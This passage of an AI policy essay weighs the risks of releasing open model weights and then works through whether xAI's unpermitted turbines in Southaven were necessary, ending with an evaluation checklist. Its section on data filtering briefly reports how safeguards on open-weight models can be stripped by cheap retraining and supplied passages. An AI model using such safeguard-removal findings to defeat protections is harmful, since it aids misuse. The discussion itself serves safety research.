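A company that discovers misuse of a closed model can ban customers, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The Nvidia letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model enables $100 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and the company notices the damage and withdraws it after two months, the damage totals $200 million. If the weights are public, the damage continues until defenders adapt, which might take two years, bringing the total to $2.4 billion. The expected loss is $20 million with a closed model and $240 million with an open one. Publishing is then worthwhile only if it brings at least $220 million of benefits that selling access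 would not. If testing and safeguards lower the chance of such damage to 2 percent, the required benefit falls to $44 million.

It is reasonable to ask a developer for evidence of safety before publication rather than wait for someone to prove harm afterwards, because a developer can publish later but can't withdraw weights it has already released. The burden of proof should be heaviest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability in a dangerous field. It should be much lighter for a model that is no more capable than one already in circulation, because keeping that model private would prevent little harm.

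Users also value the permanence of open weights, because a company that could recall its weights could strand everyone who had built on them. Closed weights are only as safe as the company's security, because thieves could steal them, and a theft would be as irreversible as a release.

Governments can still use hardware to exert some control over open-weight models after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work if they target the right chokepoints. The largest open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity, so chip sellers and cloud companies could be among them. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so control over large computers would not contain a capability for long.

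### Substitutes for keeping weights closed

The strict claim that safety requires closed weights is true only if every milder measure fails. Three are worth considering.

The first is staged release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. A developer could begin with vetted testers, then sell monitored access, and publish the weights last. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over nine months. Staging gives defenders time, but it helps only if the developer is willing to stop when a stage goes badly.

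Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A program searched for suspicious terms. One version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the documents used in the main stage of training. In another version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

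O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, whereas people can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the obstacle is still small because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost under $140 even at $4 an hour per chip. They think the harder part would be finding good training material, since the collection they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

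Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, because the model could use the information in it. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous topics, helped. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. The tests used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were small and weak by current standards. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful.

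The third measure is testing before release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. CAISI's full assessment also found the model much less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The weights were already public when officials published these results. An earlier test could have changed the decision to release them, provided the testers removed the model's safeguards and trained it further, as an attacker would. A developer whose model failed could filter the training data and retrain, or sell access without releasing the weights.

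Amodei wants this kind of testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and opposes banning open weights as a category. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The earlier estimates of delay suggest that the length of the queues depends mostly on how the regulator is set up. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects instead that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That would be true if the test failed any model whose safeguards someone could remove, since nearly all open-weight models fit that description. Most of them would pass a test of how much a model adds to existing dangers.

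### Government policy

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on open weights. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models lag further behind closed ones, but the estimates so far don't support this. In its report that July, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out doing so later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, and much of that evidence now exists for hacking.

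The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. A year later, officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. Amodei points out that forbidding American businesses to use these models would not stop criminals from using them, so such a ban would do little for safety. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models, but it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web. If so, the framework leaves out open models even though, unlike closed ones, they cannot be withdrawn.

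The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if they pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the European Commission can designate other models too. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 used about 6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, and that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, above it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's combined index of ability, while the 2023 versions of GPT-4 score between 121 and 126. A threshold based on computing power can therefore miss the more capable model.

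In a July 2026 speech, China's President Xi called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not decided how to balance the two. It could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of recent models, so it evidently did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Open release also brings the companies attention, investment and staff while a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already watches the internet closely, but thinks hacking against Chinese targets might.

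### Meta's change of course

Meta was once the best-known American advocate of open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future. He also gave business reasons for releasing Meta's models. The company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, and it lost less by giving models away than other companies would, because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

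In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, citing new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own interface. Muse Spark scores 155 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 156. Three months later Meta signed the Nvidia letter in favour of open weights. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which describes Meta poorly.

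Meta may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have stopped giving models away once it had one worth selling. If danger were the main reason, Meta would probably publish tests showing what made Muse Spark too risky to release openly, and support limits on comparable models from other companies. Meta signed a letter against premature restrictions, which fits the commercial explanation better but doesn't prove it, since a company can oppose a law and still be cautious with its own products.

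A business motive would not make Zuckerberg's argument false. Researchers and companies benefited from Meta's open models, whatever its reasons for publishing them. But Meta's later conduct is evidence that it did not think publishing its best model was necessary, even for a future it had said required openness. OpenAI and Google signed the letter too, and both publish smaller models while selling access to their best ones. As Axios noted, their signing left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, and Anthropic competes with those models for customers. The measurements of lag and misuse therefore deserve more weight than these companies' statements about what is necessary.

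## Weighing the whole case: a worked example on power for data centres

AI companies also need electricity, and many want it sooner than permits and grid connections allow. The company xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided much of the wait by parking gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no air permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

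In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines without permits. Together they can generate 495 megawatts (MW). The NAACP estimates that they could release about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

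In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that the military uses (Terrill, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, 2026). In October xAI made a stronger claim, telling an appeals court that its Grok model "would effectively cease to function" if the NAACP got the order it wanted (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

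Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request to dismiss the case, and then xAI's. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", but she has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that she found national security irrelevant to the government's motion. So no court has yet tested the claim of necessity.

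### Choosing the question

Supporters of the turbines have named several goals. The Justice Department wants to protect military operations and AI innovation. Mississippi's governor fears for the state's economy. xAI told the appeals court that the site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The military goal is the weightiest, but current military use needs very little of the power. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, told the court that people using a military system that includes Grok process nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network. If each token takes 10 joules, which is probably generous, that requires a steady 230 kilowatts, less than 0.05% of 495 MW. Other military networks may add to this. But Stanley mainly made a cost claim, much milder than xAI's, that the company would lose capacity to train future versions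 and that this would leave the department's abilities "impaired".

Brown's decision about whether to switch off turbines that customers already rely on is also separate from a legislature's decision about whether the next company may switch some on without a permit. Switching turbines off does more immediate harm than waiting would have done, but much of that harm exists only because xAI didn't wait. The company did have its regulator's approval. Still, if courts always gave such harm full weight, developers would learn to build before legal disputes were settled.

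This example is about the next company, which wants about 500 MW for AI computing. Its argument for an exemption would be:

1. Having this computing power on the company's timetable is worthwhile.
2. The company can't have it without running turbines straight away.
3. The permit rule stops the company from running them straight away.
4. The delay would do more harm than the pollution.

"AI needs electricity" is true but much weaker than the second premise, just as "AI needs copyrighted works" is weaker than "AI needs copyrighted works without permission".

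### The standard of proof and the starting probability

The burden of justification falls on xAI for two reasons. First, xAI would collect the revenue while the people of Southaven breathed the pollution, and a party that wants to impose a loss on others should have to justify it, as in a proportionality test. Second, a company can make up for some lost time later, but nobody can undo the harm from pollution that people have already breathed.

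The evaluator also has to decide how good a substitute must be. Here, a substitute counts if it provides about 500 MW within three months of the company's target date. Let *q* be the probability that no lawful route would do this, and that the permit rule therefore blocks the goal.

The record of companies that said they could not meet a rule suggests starting with a low probability that the claim is true. That record fits this case imperfectly, because most of those rules required a result, whereas an air permit is a procedure that a company can do little to speed up. The goal here also includes a date, which makes the claim more plausible, as it did with car exhaust. A starting probability of 30 percent seems reasonable, but someone else could defend 10 or 60.

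### Which constraint binds

Think tanks disagree about how much the electricity supply limits AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, while Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Neither view settles whether permits are the problem, but the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes the main obstacles to a large expansion of gas power as "institutional and regulatory".

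The answer depends on how the company plans to get its power. When several steps run at the same time, the slowest one determines when the power arrives. If a transformer takes 24 months and a permit takes 8, waiving the permit saves no time.

| Route to 500 MW | Likely slowest step | Would waiving the air permit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | Grid upgrades; some utilities report waits of up to 7 to 10 years | No |
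| Grid connection with agreed cuts at busy times | Transformers (2 to 5 years in 2024) or circuit breakers (almost 3 years in late 2023) | No |
| Large permanent turbines | Usually delivery, because manufacturers have long backlogs | Rarely |
| Turbines on trailers | The permit | Yes, by months |

The waiting times for grid equipment come from *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) and may have changed since. Based on these figures, the third premise is plausible for turbines on trailers and mostly false for everything else. Relaxing environmental permits for AI in general would therefore achieve much less than its supporters expect.

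xAI started running turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025, and the state approved permits for permanent ones there in March 2026. If xAI had waited for a permit for the first turbines, and it had also arrived that March, they would have started about eight months later than they did.

### Flexible demand as a substitute

The best-known substitute for new power plants comes from the same Duke University study. Grid operators need enough capacity for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year, which leaves much of it idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues asked how much new load the grid could take if the new users cut back during those hours.

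They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions that serve 95 percent of the country's peak load. In each region, they treated the highest past summer and winter demand as ceilings. They added a constant new load and calculated how much of it its users would have to cut to keep total demand below those ceilings.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
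|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In the first row, users give up the equivalent of 22 hours at full power over 85 hours, an average cut of about 26 percent. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) estimates that a very large data centre could cut roughly a quarter of its power for several hours, mainly by postponing work and slowing its chips. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that somewhat slower AI services on the hottest days are an acceptable trade-off.

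The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies Memphis, could take 3.5 GW under the 0.25 percent limit. A 495 MW data centre would use 14 percent of that. TVA also has such an arrangement with Google, which agreed in 2025 to reduce its demand when TVA needs it to, according to Canary Media's *As data centers go up*.

The main criticism came in November 2026 from Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. They modelled 16 regions hour by hour and agreed that users would give up very little energy overall, less than 0.1 percent for 50 GW of new load. But 14 of the 16 regions would need a cut of more than 90 percent in at least one hour of the year, when a data centre would have to shut down almost completely or supply its own power.

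Many operators won't accept a shutdown. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* describes a common industry standard that allows only 1.6 hours of downtime a year, whereas Johnson and colleagues expect an average of 16 hours a year with some cut in power. Batteries, which xAI's site already has, could cover part of this, and turbines could cover the rest. If emissions are proportional to running time, turbines that could emit 1,700 tons in a year would emit about 3 tons in 16 hours. A company could therefore keep its turbines as backup and avoid almost all the pollution, provided it could get a grid connection.

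Getting that connection may be the hardest part. Norris and colleagues left transmission lines out of their analysis and warn that a new data centre could overload local ones even when the region has power to spare. Companies also tend to build where the grid has little spare capacity. Johnson and colleagues expect about 13 GW of new data centres by 2030 in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but their model would place less than 4 GW there. Without new power plants, data centres in that region would face cuts to their power in more than 550 hours a year.

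Johnson and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds, mainly because they too ignored local lines. That label isn't quite right, because they also assumed that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which lowers the estimates. Flexible demand is a real alternative for many new data centres, but neither study shows that a flexible data centre could have connected to the grid in Memphis within months.

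### Updating the probability

A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. You can update a probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio and converting back.

The first piece of evidence is that xAI kept adding turbines, from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026. If a company had no other way to get power in time, the probability that it would do this is perhaps 90 percent. But it might well do the same if turbines were merely the easiest option, particularly after a regulator had approved them, so that probability is perhaps 60 percent. The ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which is weak support for the claim.

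The second piece of evidence is Google's agreement with TVA. Such a deal is more likely if flexible connections are a practical alternative (60 percent) than if they aren't (30 percent), so the ratio is 0.5. It would be lower if the deal showed that a new 500 MW site could connect within months.

The starting probability of 30 percent means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 gives odds of 0.32, or a probability of 24 percent. A starting probability of 10 percent would have given 8 percent, and 60 percent would have given 53 percent.

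Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something the other doesn't. Ten news articles about the same ruling count as one piece of evidence. The ratios are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic dispute a particular number.

### Keeping, relaxing or redesigning the rule

A legislature has at least three options: keep the permit rule, exempt temporary turbines, or create a fast permit. Suppose the fast permit takes two months and requires pollution controls that cost $10 million and remove 80 percent of the harm.

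The other figures are also assumptions. Having the computing power a month sooner is worth $20 million to the public. Pollution from uncontrolled turbines does $5 million of harm a month. (At $20,000 a ton, the nitrogen oxides alone account for about $2.8 million, and the rest allows for soot and other pollutants.) If the rule doesn't block the goal, the company still pays $10 million extra for a substitute. Over the eight months that an ordinary permit takes, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

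- Keep the rule: 0.24 × 8 × 20 + 0.76 × 10 = 46
- Exempt the turbines: 8 × 5 = 40
- Create a fast permit: 0.24 × 2 × 20 + 6 × 1 + 10 = 26

The fast permit is cheapest. The next table changes one input at a time to see whether it stays cheapest.

| Change | Keep | Exempt | Fast permit | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 40 | 26 | Fast permit |
| Starting probability of 10% | 22 | 40 | 19 | Fast permit |
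| Starting probability of 60% | 89 | 40 | 37 | Fast permit |
| A month is worth $2 million | 11 | 40 | 17 | Keep |
| A month is worth $200 million | 392 | 40 | 112 | Exempt |
| Pollution does $0.5 million of harm a month | 46 | 4 | 20 | Exempt |
| Pollution does $50 million of harm a month | 46 | 400 | 80 | Keep |

The probability that the rule blocks the goal, *q*, took the most work to estimate, but the fast permit is cheapest for any *q* between about 5 and 60 percent if the other inputs stay the same. The value of a month and the harm from pollution matter much more, because both are uncertain by a factor of several.

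Harm from pollution is the easier of the two to investigate. xAI disputes that its turbines have caused any violation of air quality standards. At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* cites an allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If we tripled our estimate of the harm to match that allegation, the fast permit would still be the cheapest option, at $38 million. Air monitors and health studies could narrow the range.

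The value of a month is harder to estimate. xAI told the appeals court that a shutdown would cost it "billions of dollars". Losses of $2.4 billion over a year would be $200 million a month, enough to justify an exemption according to the table. But the public would lose less than xAI, because many of xAI's customers would switch to other models and its competitors would gain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, so 495 MW is under 2 percent of the total.

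If a month really is worth $200 million, speeding up the permit is nearly as good as waiving it. A permit that took two weeks would lower the expected cost of that option to about $42 million, compared with $40 million for an exemption. The company's argument therefore supports hiring more permit staff far better than it supports letting turbines run without controls. The totals also don't show who bears the cost. Even if an exemption's total cost is low, it falls on the people who live nearby, and a legislature could require the company to compensate them.

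### Mistakes an evaluator can make

xAI's profit from its claim is a reason to check the claim, but not enough to reject it. Someone who distrusts xAI may reject it anyway, and a sign of this mistake is that their criticism would be the same whatever the evidence was. Rejecting every claim from which the speaker benefits would also rule out most people who know the subject. Google and Nvidia belong to an alliance that promotes flexible connections, and they would benefit from connecting sooner. Two of the three critics of the Duke study work at a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities, which earn returns on new equipment. Both groups may still be right about the grid.

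Another mistake is to treat continued progress as proof that a rule did not slow it. AI data centres grew to 30 GW while permit rules were in force, but without those rules they might have reached 32 GW. The mistake is easy to spot when someone cites growth without estimating what it would have been without the rule. The Southaven turbines are particularly poor evidence that permits are harmless, since xAI ran them without permits.

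Evaluators also generalise from small tests, and a warning sign is a conclusion that leaves out the size of the test. In the copyright debate, they assume that what holds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters holds for a frontier model. For electricity, Johnson and colleagues mention one working AI data centre that cut its power by 25 percent for three hours, but that doesn't show that a 500 MW site could cut 90 percent. *Grid Operational Benefit Analysis of Data Center Spatial Flexibility* (2025) finds that moving 20 to 30 percent of computing work between sites captures most of the savings, but it used a model grid with 73 connection points.

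Finally, an evaluator who has shown that X isn't necessary may then treat it as useless and leave the cost of a substitute out of the calculation. Omitting the $10 million for a substitute would have made keeping the rule look cheaper than an exemption, at $38 million against $40 million. Newspapers were not necessary for a working Norwegian model, but they improved it, and their publishers can fairly ask to be paid for that.

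### Checklist

1. Copy the claim from its original source, including words such as "today's leading".
2. Decide whether it is an impossibility, cost, rivalry or inevitability claim. If it is more than one, test each separately.
3. Specify the goal: what capability, by what date, at what price and for whom. Keep it the same throughout.
4. Write out the four premises and mark the ones in dispute.
5. Work out who would bear the loss if the constraint went, and which mistake would be harder to undo. Use this to set the burden of proof.
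6. Decide how good a substitute has to be before looking for one.
7. Choose a base rate and write down why it may not fit.
8. List the substitutes, including licences, backup supplies and using less of X. Ask who searched for them and how hard.
9. Find the slowest step. Check that removing the constraint would shorten the total time.
10. If the claim involves a rival, ask whether the rival is trying, whether it will succeed soon enough to matter, and whether its success would harm those who held back.
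11. Update the probability on each independent piece of evidence once.
12. Compare keeping, removing and redesigning the constraint. Include the cost of the substitute.
13. Vary each uncertain input across its plausible range. Look for more evidence on whichever one changes the answer.
14. Apply the same steps to the opposing side's claim.
15. Write down what evidence would change the conclusion, and when to look again.
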